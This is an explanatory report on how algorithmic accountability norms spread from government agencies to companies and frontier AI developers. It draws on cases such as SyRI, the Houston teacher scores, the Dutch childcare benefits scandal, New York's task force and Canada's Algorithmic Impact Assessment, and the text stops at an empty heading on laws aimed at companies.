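# How algorithmic accountability norms spread from government to companies to frontier AI developers

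## Background: what an accountability norm is and how one spreads

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who build or use an algorithm to explain and justify it to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. The algorithm may be anything from a short scoring formula to a large AI model. From about 2016, campaigners, researchers and courts pressed governments to assess the algorithms they used, list them publicly and sometimes stop using them. Companies later adopted similar practices. Developers of the most capable AI models now publish reports on their models' risks, along with policies for limiting those risks.

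This sequence looks like a norm spreading outward from government. A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of organisation should behave, whether or not a law requires it. It spreads, or diffuses, when an earlier adopter influences a later one to take it up. But similar practices can have other causes, and some AI practices seem to have spread the other way, from companies to legislatures. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of accountability narrow enough to exclude publicity, and a theory of why organisations copy each other.

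### Accountability as a relationship

Much of the research on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union by Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, his term for whoever hears the account, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

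Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to score claimants by their likelihood of committing fraud, and sends investigators to the people with high scores. If a parliamentary committee summons the agency's director, asks why claimants from poor districts score higher, finds the answer weak and cuts the program's funding, that is accountability, with the agency as the actor and the committee as the forum. If the agency only posts a description of the program on its website, Bovens would call that transparency. Anyone may read the description, but nobody in particular has the job of reading it, and the agency doesn't have to answer questions and faces no consequences if the description is poor. Transparency can give a forum the information it needs, but it does not create a forum.

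Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish but still win redress for people. Consequences can be as informal as a ruined reputation, and they can come from another body, as when auditors expose waste and parliament acts on it.

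The Netherlands had a real system much like the one in the example. SyRI combined government records to flag possible benefit fraud, and the state used it only in neighbourhoods it considered problematic. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both criticised the legal basis in advance, but parliament approved the legislation without debate. Campaigners later filed a freedom of information request, learned little from the documents about how the system worked, and then sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation breached the right to privacy, and the government did not appeal. The earlier critics had raised many of the right concerns but had no power to make the government address them.

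In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, the philosopher Johnson (2022) adapted Bovens's definition to algorithms. She argued that the people and organisations that design and use an algorithm can be the actor, but the algorithm itself cannot, because it has no obligations and cannot answer questions or suffer a penalty. Making an algorithm's workings visible therefore helps only to the extent that it helps someone question those people. Johnson also noted that Bovens describes settled practices, in which both sides agree that an account is due. It would be odd to conclude that a company is not accountable simply because it denies owing anyone an explanation. Repeated demands, and even grudging answers, can build the obligation over time.

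In 2022 Johnson thought algorithmic accountability was still at that stage, mainly because it lacked standards. After a bridge collapses, investigators can compare each beam with accepted rules for how it should be made and installed and how much load it should bear. She found no comparable rules for choosing training data or for deciding when a model is accurate enough to use.

Timing is also a difficulty. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, in that the actor answers for what it has done, but many of the practices that reformers want for AI come earlier. For example, an organisation completes an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of possible harm, before it uses a system. Johnson's argument suggests a way to reconcile the two, since public decisions taken in advance can supply the standard against which a forum later judges the actor. On that reading, an impact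 assessment is part of accountability only if somebody can later hold the agency to it, and is otherwise planning, which may still be useful.

### Agencies, companies and frontier developers

The forum and its powers vary widely between the organisations that build and use algorithms. A government agency answers to ministers, parliaments, courts, auditors and ombudsmen, most of whom have formal powers. An ordinary company, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or an employer that filters job applications by software, answers to a more mixed group. Johnson lists boards of directors, regulators, employees, customers and activist groups that can organise a boycott. She also notes that the law on corporate secrets probably limits what anyone can force a company to reveal.

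Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One model may serve millions of people for purposes its developer never foresaw, so the developer can hardly justify each result as an agency can justify a decision on a claim. Outsiders instead ask how the developer tested the model, which safeguards it applied and what it would do if the model became dangerous. Much of what these companies publish in reply began as a voluntary promise. Bovens's definition allows this, because an obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor must still feel bound by it. A frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models, fits the definition only if someone can question the developer about it and make the developer face consequences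 for departing from it.

An organisation can also be accountable to one audience and not to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows an example from research on the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it but hardly to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics both talk about accountability, but they mean accountability to different groups. Similarly, a benefits agency can satisfy its minister while claimants have nowhere to appeal, and an AI developer can keep its investors well informed without answering to the people its systems affect. Lechterman recommends asking who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard.

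Even researchers who study algorithmic accountability disagree about what it means. Donia (2022), in *Normative Logics of Algorithmic Accountability*, found five ideas of it in the academic literature: verification, representation, social licence, fiduciary duty and legal compliance. An agency and a software company that both endorse "algorithmic accountability" may therefore have adopted quite different norms.

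### The life of a norm

Political scientists studied states to develop a theory of how norms spread. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A company's managers can therefore fully agree that public agencies should justify their decisions to citizens without thinking that this norm applies to them. Before the norm can spread to companies, someone has to persuade managers that a company like theirs is similar to a public agency in the relevant way.

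Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed people whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others, usually through an organisation. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, came away from the battle of Solferino in 1859 determined that armies should treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and he helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many norms never get past this stage. If enough states accept the norm, a cascade follows, in which governments adopt it to gain legitimacy, to conform with their peers or to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

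A norm reaches a tipping point between emergence and cascade, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted it. Their main example is women's suffrage, which took from 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls Convention on women's rights in the United States, until 1930 to be adopted by twenty states. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, including some where no domestic movement was pressing for it. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty that December.

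The one-third figure is a rough regularity among states, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do. It would be unwise to apply the figure to frontier developers, who are so few that a third of them might be three companies. Another of their observations applies better: some adopters are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain both produced land mines, so they added much more to the ban by renouncing them than a country that neither made nor used them. Still, the ban spread without unanimous support, since the United States refused to sign.

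Finnemore and Sikkink offer mostly hypotheses about which norms succeed. Norms seem to do better when they are clear and specific, and when campaigners can connect them to something people already accept. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people seem to spread especially well when the chain from cause to injury is short. That might explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, did not. Other scholars doubt that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states still permit.

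Finnemore and Sikkink's most practical point for tracing a norm is that norms prompt people to justify themselves, and those justifications are evidence of the norm. When the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. By the same reasoning, a developer that apologises for releasing a model without a safety report has acknowledged an expectation that it publish one. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from obedience to it, so they can observe a norm even where behaviour has not changed.

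### Why organisations come to resemble each other

Sociologists asked a similar question about schools, hospitals and firms. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, first published in 1983) describes three processes that make the organisations in a field more alike: coercive, mimetic and normative. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review, explains how each one works.

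Coercive pressure comes from whoever holds power over an organisation, usually the state but sometimes a large customer, such as one that buys only from suppliers with a particular certificate. The clearest example for AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (Li and Freeborn, 2025) discusses in a study of AI in accounting. The act sorts systems by risk and attaches legal duties to them, and firms adjust because non-compliance carries penalties.

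Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty. Managers who do not know what works copy organisations that appear successful. Frontier developers faced that kind of uncertainty when they began to write safety policies, and several published documents resembling the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic released in 2023. In one study covered by Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, a bank trying to learn from other firms copied prestigious firms and those from which it had hired executives. AI researchers also change employers often, so practices can spread between developers in a similar way.

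In this scheme, normative pressure comes from shared ideas of proper conduct, which professions pass on through training. One of Li and Freeborn's examples is draft guidance from the international accountants' federation on the ethical use of AI. An auditor who has learned to require traceable records will require them for AI systems too, whoever the employer is.

The three pressures are hard to separate in practice, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that few studies have examined how they interact. Johnson observes that industries often adopt voluntary standards to fend off regulation. In those cases the state has exerted pressure without passing a law, though the standard may look like the work of conscientious professionals or of firms copying one another.

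### Adoption on paper

An organisation can also adopt a practice in its formal structure without changing its daily work, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan named decoupling in 1977. In Boxenbaum and Jonsson's account of their theory, some organisations do this because the social expectations they face may be inefficient to meet or may contradict each other. The benefits agency might appoint an ethics board and publish an impact assessment while its investigators go on working through the same list of names. Decoupling depends on outsiders taking the agency at its word, so an organisation that decouples has reason to avoid close inspection, or at least to control it. Observers can therefore look at whether a company that publishes a safety policy also lets independent people check its conduct, a risk that a decoupling company would avoid.

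In 1992, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise her work, the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that American equal employment laws led organisations to change their structures and later their practices, but that the organisations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. The laws were vague, so employers devised their own signs of good faith, such as anti-discrimination policies and internal grievance procedures. Edelman's later research found that as these became common, judges began to accept their existence as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, sometimes without asking whether the procedures worked. She called this the endogeneity of law, meaning that organisations help determine the content of the laws that regulate them. If she is right, a legislature that turns a company's practice into a legal duty may make the practice stricter, or may only give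 it legal approval.

### Four tests for whether a norm spread

Similar documents are weak evidence of diffusion. A bank and a benefits agency that both face complaints about biased scores may independently decide to write down what data the system uses, how well it performs for different groups and where it fails, because they face the same problem and it has only so many sensible answers. Each may also have borrowed separately from a common source, such as environmental review or financial auditing. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that many researchers in their own field studied how practices diffuse and assumed that organisations were growing more alike, but those who measured it got mixed results. American college programmes became less uniform as their field matured. In a study of British public bodies, most complied with the pressures on them, but far fewer converged on a common practice.

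A claim that an accountability norm passed from one organisation to another should therefore face four questions:

1. Did the earlier practice come first?
2. Is there documented contact between the two organisations, through people, citations or contracts?
3. Did the later adopter copy content?
4. Did conduct change?

Knowing which practice came first rules out many explanations of how a norm spread. Model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses, test results and limits, came out of a research group at Google, so companies cannot have learned all their accountability practices from government. But the order alone is not enough to show that one practice influenced another, because one may have come first by coincidence.

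Evidence of contact between two organizations makes it more likely that a norm spread from one to the other than that each developed it separately. This evidence could be a company policy that cites a government questionnaire, an official who leaves to run a company's review process, or a contract that requires a supplier to fill in a form. Shared content is stronger evidence of copying when it is unusual. Any two assessments will ask about bias, but few would independently arrive at the same four risk levels with the same thresholds. Comparing the content also shows what the copier left out. If a company adopts an agency's questions but drops the duty to publish the answers, the paperwork has spread without the outside forum that could judge those answers.

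Whether a norm changes conduct is a separate question, because a practice can spread without changing anything. It is also the hardest question to answer, because the best evidence is usually internal to the organisation, such as a launch that managers delayed, a system they withdrew or a safeguard they paid for. A negative answer may also be premature. The employers in Edelman's study changed their structures before their practices. Johnson argues that even an evasive corporate report strengthens the public's belief that it is entitled to such reports, which makes the next evasion a little harder.

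## Why governments were asked first, and how far that is true

Campaigners had an advantage when they asked about government algorithms, because public agencies already had to account for their decisions. In many countries an agency that takes away someone's job, benefit or liberty has to give reasons and offer a hearing. Freedom-of-information law lets outsiders request its documents, and elected councillors or members of parliament can summon its managers. Campaigners could ask that these duties cover software too. They usually had to establish first that a company owed anyone an answer before they could question its algorithms.

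People also often cannot go elsewhere for government services. A customer who distrusts one bank's credit scoring can try another bank, but the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described the city as in many cases the exclusive provider of essential services. According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Dutch data protection authority, considered the tax authority's privacy violations especially serious because citizens have no choice about dealing with the government.

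### The Houston teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district began rating teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for that grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. For several years, half of a teacher's appraisal depended on student performance, which the district measured by this score whenever it could. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the first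 three years.

SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. The district could not see them, did not check the scores, and refused public-records requests because the information was proprietary, so freedom-of-information law was little help. The district told teachers that correcting even a known mistake in one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

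The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. They could do so because the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to take property without due process, and a public teacher's contract counts as property. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals because the urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. Smith reasoned that teachers, too, needed a chance to check the evidence against them.

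His narrow ruling of May 2017 allowed the claim about unfair procedure to proceed but rejected three others, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. Smith wrote that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He also did not require SAS to publish its code. If a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the district had to give up the policy.

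Education Week (2017) reported that the parties settled that autumn. According to the union's account, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

The legal duty therefore fell on the agency, not on the company that wrote the algorithm. A private school could have bought the same software and dismissed teachers on its scores without facing this constitutional claim. The claim did not always succeed against governments either. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court had allowed judges to consider a computerised risk score at sentencing, as long as the score did not decide the sentence. Some legislators went further than the courts. Idaho barred vendors from claiming trade secrecy over the tools that courts use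 to assess defendants before trial. The AI Now Institute (2019), a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, pointed this out to the city's task force.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanding the money back. Among other things, it looked at whether a parent had a second nationality. Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, lists three uses of this information: assessing claims, fighting organised fraud and automatically classifying applicants by risk. The authority did not need the information for any of these purposes and should have deleted it in January 2014. In May 2018 its systems still held dual-nationality records on more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

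The consequences were much larger than in Houston. A parliamentary report found that officials had hidden information from parliament or misled it, and the government resigned in early 2021. That November the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In April 2022 it imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held data on 270,000 people (Techzine, *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*).

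Compensation has cost far more than the fines, and it continues. Recognised victims received at least €30,000 each. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (summarised in Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The ministry will not ask for the money back. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a judgment holding the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Within days, the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put questions to the responsible minister in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

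An internal investigation found that the tax office had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). People were therefore applying the same prejudice by hand, so an algorithm was not solely to blame. The case is also poor evidence that public overseers prevent harm. The tax authority answered to a parliament, courts and a regulator, yet it kept the nationality data for more than four years after it should have deleted it. Once the overseers had the facts, however, they could impose consequences that few companies face.

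### New York City's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill requiring agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test the systems. Vacca had been unable to explain the systems' results to constituents who asked. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history published by AI Now, describes how the bill was weakened. City officials warned that people would game the systems or breach their security. *Automated Decision System Task Force* (Greyerbiehl, 2019) notes that they also worried about their contracts with vendors. A later draft would have required the mayor to provide a public list of systems instead, but that requirement was also dropped in negotiations. In December 2017 the council voted 47–0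 for what was left, a task force to make recommendations.

The law, Local Law 49 of 2018, set the task force six questions:

1. Which systems should be subject to oversight?
2. How could a person affected by a decision get an explanation of it?
3. How could the city tell whether a system disproportionately affected people of a particular race, age, sex or other protected group?
4. What should the city do for people harmed by such a system?
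5. What should it publish about each system?
6. Could it archive the systems and their data?

The task force had 20 unpaid members, including three city officials as chairs, and 18 months to answer. Members from outside government kept asking which algorithms the city used. In April 2019, two task force members told the council that the city had not identified any to them (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). The city cited privacy and security, but the two thought nobody could weigh those concerns without basic details of real systems. At the same hearing, one of the chairs revealed that the city did not plan to produce a list. AI Now then compiled its own from press reports and public documents.

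Stoyanovich and Barocas also described a project called "ADS Cards", a set of questions for the people who built or ran each system. It drew on academic work, including the model cards paper by Google researchers. This is early evidence of a practice moving from a company's research group towards government, although the city stopped the project before it produced anything.

The task force did see four examples before it finished, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. Its November 2019 report recommended a central office to guide agencies, a way to rank systems so that the most important got attention first, and more public education. Members could not agree on how to define an automated decision system, because the definition in the law was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet with a summing formula. They also disagreed about whether the new office should have enforcement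 powers, so the report did not propose any.

The mayor created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer on the day he released the report. A week later, a councillor introduced a bill for annual reporting on agencies' systems, which would have restored part of what the council had dropped in 2017. A city spokesperson told MuckRock that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations" (*With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*). PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reported that some former task force members wished they had achieved more.

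The critics seem right about the main weakness, since Local Law 49 did not oblige the city to follow the task force's recommendations or release proprietary information. The council could question the chairs in public, so it would count as a forum in Bovens's sense, but it had not given the task force the power to obtain the information the task force needed. The Houston teachers learned more by suing, because the lawsuit forced the district to admit under questioning that it never checked the scores.

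### What the first public-sector policies had in common

*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021) includes New York among its cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, produced it with the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, which brings together governments and civil society groups. Their researchers built a database of more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, interviewed officials and campaigners in six countries as well as in Amsterdam and New York, and tested their findings at two meetings with people from the field.

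The paper sorted the policies into eight types: principles and guidelines, bans, public transparency, impact assessments, audits, independent oversight, rights to a hearing and appeal, and purchasing conditions. Most governments had acted through voluntary measures or executive orders rather than legislation. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, for example, was voluntary, and campaigners wanted parliament to make it law. Agencies mostly used impact assessments to review themselves, often without publishing the results, and audits were largely one-off.

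The study identified six conditions for implementing such policies, among them binding law backed by pressure from journalists and campaigners. Officials also needed to know what a policy covered. Governments used different terms for what they regulated, including "algorithms", "automated decision systems" and "data analytics", and agencies were often unsure whether the rules applied to them. Transparency had to suit its audience, since source code may help a specialist but a benefits claimant needs a plain explanation.

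The study did not measure whether the policies worked, because most were only two or three years old, and it concentrated on Europe and North America. Its inclusion of only public-sector policies is a bigger limitation for the question of who was asked first. The study shows that governments received many demands and turned relatively few into binding duties, but it cannot show that companies received the same demands later.

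### Demands that covered companies too

Some of the best-known early demands did not distinguish between governments and companies. *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, by Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues, is addressed to everyone who creates algorithms, and its examples range from companies' pricing to criminal sentencing. It comes from the community around FAT/ML, an annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Its five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. An algorithm's creators would write a "social impact statement" answering questions about each principle, such as who is responsible if users are harmed and how error rates differ between groups. They would review the statement during design, before launch and after launch, and publish it when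 the system went live.

The 13 authors included researchers at Google and Microsoft. The Microsoft researcher, Barocas, had co-founded the workshop and later sat on New York's task force, so he carried these ideas into both settings. But the procedure did not specify who would receive the statements or set a penalty for leaving one out. A company could follow all of it and still be, by Bovens's definition, transparent but not accountable.

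By 2018 critics routinely discussed public and private systems together. *Algorithmic Accountability*, a primer from the American research institute Data & Society, discusses both risk scores in criminal courts and Facebook's advertising tools, which the news organisation ProPublica had shown could be used to discriminate by race and age. Researchers were auditing commercial face-analysis products in the same period. Two tenants also raised concerns about a private system at one of the New York task force's forums, where they spoke about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance to their building. The task force accepted that private systems could pose similar risks, but its mandate covered only the city's own systems.

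Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is stronger evidence against a simple government-first sequence because it is binding. It applies to both companies and public agencies. It gives people rights to notice, a hearing and an explanation when a computer makes certain decisions about them, and it requires data protection impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data. Some of the rights apply only to "solely automated" decisions, so an organisation may be able to avoid granting them by having a person approve the result.

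The Dutch regulator issued its fines against the tax authority under the GDPR, which it could also have used against a bank. Of the 3,304 fines that Enforcement Tracker lists, 398, or about one in eight, were in the public sector and education.

The claim that governments came first is truer of the United States than of Europe. The United States had no general data protection law, so campaigners there relied on constitutional rights that bind only the government, and on city councils, which could most easily regulate their own agencies. As a result, the demand for a fair chance to contest a score reached American public employers first, while in Europe the GDPR placed a similar duty on companies and public agencies at the same time.

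The demands that an organisation list all the algorithms it uses and publish their source code also began with government. Both rest on the idea that the public is entitled to know how it is governed, which is hard to extend to a private firm. AI Now's 2018 proposal for impact assessments was also written for public agencies, but the earlier social impact statement, which made much the same request, was addressed to everyone. Demands to explain decisions, compare errors between groups and allow outside audits also reached companies and governments at about the same time. A company that later adopted one of these practices may have been responding to a direct request, so its adoption is evidence of spread from government only if some record connects the two.

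## Impact assessments: from a government questionnaire to company review

Impact assessments began as a way to protect the environment. The United States made them a legal duty in the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. A federal agency that wants to build a dam has to describe the likely damage, set out alternatives and invite comments, and opponents can sue if the study is poor. The agency may still build the dam, because the US Supreme Court ruled in a 1989 case about a ski resort that the act requires agencies to make informed decisions but doesn't forbid unwise ones.

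Governments later applied the idea to personal data. In 2002 the US Congress required federal agencies to assess how new computer systems would affect privacy, and Canada's government set a similar requirement for its departments that year.

*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) notes that researchers who proposed algorithmic impact assessments drew on environmental and human rights assessments. The precedents were not very encouraging. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* found that officials often did the minimum. In the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK, they tended to start assessing new regulations late in policymaking.

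The AI Now Institute published its proposal for public agencies in April 2018. An agency would first disclose which automated systems it used or planned to buy. It would assess each one for bias and other harm, let outside researchers study it, and answer public comments before buying it. People who thought an assessment inadequate could challenge it. In Bovens's terms, the agency would have had to answer to a forum with some power. Two of the proposal's four authors also worked for technology companies, Kate Crawford at Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker at Google.

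Canadian officials were designing their own assessment in the same year. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* presented it partly as a way to earn public trust, citing a May 2018 poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who could get government support such as employment insurance. The shared name and the timing suggest that the officials knew of AI Now's proposal. But AI Now relied on outside researchers and public comment, while Canada built a questionnaire that a department fills in about its own system.

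### How Canada's tool scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It covers any technology that makes or supports an official decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests, from a simple set of rules to a neural network. An assistant deputy minister, usually the one in charge of the programme, must complete an impact assessment and publish the result before the system goes live. The government must also keep the right to test any proprietary software it uses, a right the Houston school district lacked for the software that scored its teachers.

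The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions carry up to 169 points:

- 55 for the data the system uses
- 52 for its impact on people and the environment
- 22 for the project, including the reasons for automating
- 17 for the system's capabilities and who developed it
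- 15 for the algorithm
- 8 for the type of decision

Questions about data are therefore worth slightly more points than questions about impact. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consulting people and 67 for safeguards such as bias testing, records of each decision and a way to appeal.

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level and what the department must do. The main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive were:

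| Level | Score | Outside experts | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Software may decide | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A human must decide | Head of department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, departments must also tell people that an automated system is in use, and explain the decision to anyone who is refused a benefit or service. At Level I, a general explanation on a website is enough.

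Suppose a benefits agency wants to score claimants by their likelihood of committing fraud, and its answers to the questionnaire produce 90 of a possible 169 risk points. That is 53%, which puts the system at Level III, where a human must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. If the agency earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, its risk score drops by 15%. The system therefore stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but one more point lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45%. That puts the system at Level II, where the software may decide alone and nobody senior has to approve it.

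A single mitigation point can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a department could earn a point by consulting colleagues elsewhere in government. A department with no safeguards also gets the same score as one with 61 points. Deducting a small amount for each safeguard would avoid both problems.

Another weakness is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for measures it can't confirm. But it may reward ignorance about risks, because a department that never investigated a possible harm can score lower than one that investigated and found it.

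*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) warned of a related danger, that organisations would define "impacts" as measures that suit their own procedures but are remote from the harm people suffer. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts old employment insurance claims show some of this. New information about a claim may require staff to recalculate it, and about 300,000 recalculations arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department planned to close the cases with no predicted change and have staff concentrate on the rest.

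On an older version of the questionnaire, the system received 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I. At that level, it needed no outside review, and the department did not have to notify claimants. The rating may be reasonable, since staff would check a random sample of closed cases and recalculate a claim if the claimant asked, although claimants who don't know about the model have little reason to ask.

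The department reported that the model correctly identified unchanged claims 90% of the time. It wrote that the worst error would be to mark a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more money, but still expected "little to no impact" on claimants' economic interests. It justified its ratings for rights and for equality with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. It had consulted nobody outside the federal government. Anyone can find these flaws because Canada requires departments to publish these assessments, but the directive gives readers no formal way to make the department reconsider.

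### Few assessments and no penalties

Departments published few assessments at first. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the secretariat counted five since the directive took effect. They pointed out that the directive applied only to systems developed or bought after April 2020, that the pandemic had diverted staff, and that some departments might not know about the rules. By August 2024 the total was 22, nearly half of them for immigration systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

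*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government's first AI register, released in November 2025, listed 409 systems. The register counts systems of all kinds, and 86% of them serve internal purposes. Many probably make no decision about anyone's rights and so would not need an assessment, which is why 22 out of 409 is not a compliance rate.

The possible consequences of breaking the rules range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but Bitar and colleagues found that the secretariat had not disciplined anyone. In a note for a parliamentary committee, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the immigration department stated that neither it nor its employees had ever been found in breach of the directive. This could reflect good compliance or weak checking.

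The reviews led to changes in the rules. Bitar and colleagues found that the directive left out internal services, so a department could use AI to choose its own staff without an assessment. Departments had to check their data for bias but not the model, and they did not have to publish outside experts' findings. In April 2023 the government extended the directive to internal services and required departments to publish both the assessment and the experts' findings before launching a system (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

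The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) concentrated on enforcement. It proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming that each system complied, and that departments record complaints and every time staff overruled the software. It also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as police acting against someone solely because of a predicted crime score. Another proposal would loosen the rules by ending the duty to release government-owned source code. The government adopted at least some of the changes, since departments must approve their assessments as well as complete them, according to the 2026 tool page. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules.

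Canada's system comes closer to accountability than most because it names a responsible official, sets a standard in advance and gives a central body the power to act. Bitar and colleagues report that public bodies in other jurisdictions have drawn on it, so it has spread between governments. It is harder to show that it has also spread to companies.

### Data protection law

European companies had a similar duty before Canada's directive existed. The EU's GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment whenever an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It lists automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects as one example.

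A bank that wants software to decide loan applications must therefore describe how the software will use applicants' data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and plan safeguards. If a high risk remains, the bank has to consult the data protection authority before using the software. An organisation that ignores these duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

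The bank does not have to publish the assessment, so an applicant it rejects may never see it. The authority can demand a copy and so can act as a forum, but outsiders cannot examine the bank's reasoning as they can a Canadian department's.

This duty did spread from government to companies, in that governments were using privacy assessments well before the GDPR made them compulsory for business. But it spread through data protection law and owed little to the campaigns about public-sector algorithms. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), clearly shows its influence on staff. European practitioners often traced their knowledge of responsible AI to the GDPR. In the four studies that compared priorities, practitioners consistently ranked privacy first.

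### Laws and bills aimed at companies

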